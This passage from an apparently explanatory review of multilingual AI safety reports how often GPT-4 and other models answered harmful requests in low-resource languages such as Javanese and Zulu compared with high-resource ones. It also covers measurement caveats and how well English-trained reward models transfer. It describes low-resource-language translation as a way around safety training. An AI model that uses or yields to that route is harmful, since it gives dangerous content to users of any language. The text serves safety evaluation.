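The best-known safety figures also come from Shen and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in 18 languages. Between 0% and 2% of its relevant answers were harmful in nine high-resource languages, including Turkish, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource languages. The paper's summary gives 35% for the low-resource group, but the published rates for the individual languages average 30%. The rate for Javanese was 34%, but GPT-4 gave a relevant answer to only 79% of the Javanese requests, so about 27% of all its answers in Javanese were harmful.

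These rates are rough, since Shen and colleagues machine-translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 classify them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that in such tests it is hard to tell a safety failure from a grammatical one when the model writes the language badly. Still, a difference between 1% and 30% is too large to be noise.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 review, cites an even wider gap for GPT-4, with harmful requests succeeding 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. The 79% combines results for several languages, and Lucas and colleagues give a little over 50% for Zulu. The review also describes a 2026 study by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who found that safety weakened steadily across 12 Indian languages as the amount of data fell.

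The direction of the effect has therefore held up, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its rates are a poor guide to the size of the gap in the models of late 2026. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to produce in English, but they cite Shen and colleagues' test of GPT-4. Developers may provide better figures, because the voluntary, non-binding commitments launched at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 include evaluating their models in multiple languages, according to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026).

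English alignment carries over better to languages in roughly class 3 and above than to those below. English preference data helps a lot in Spanish, Turkish or Korean, especially for reasoning and for refusing plainly harmful requests, though Chinese chat still needs Chinese preference data even though Chinese has plenty of data. Indonesian is a borderline case. Reward models do well on translated pairs but less well on IndoPref's questions about translation and safety. In Bodo or Santali, English-trained reward models are barely better than chance, so developers can't rely on them to judge quality or safety.
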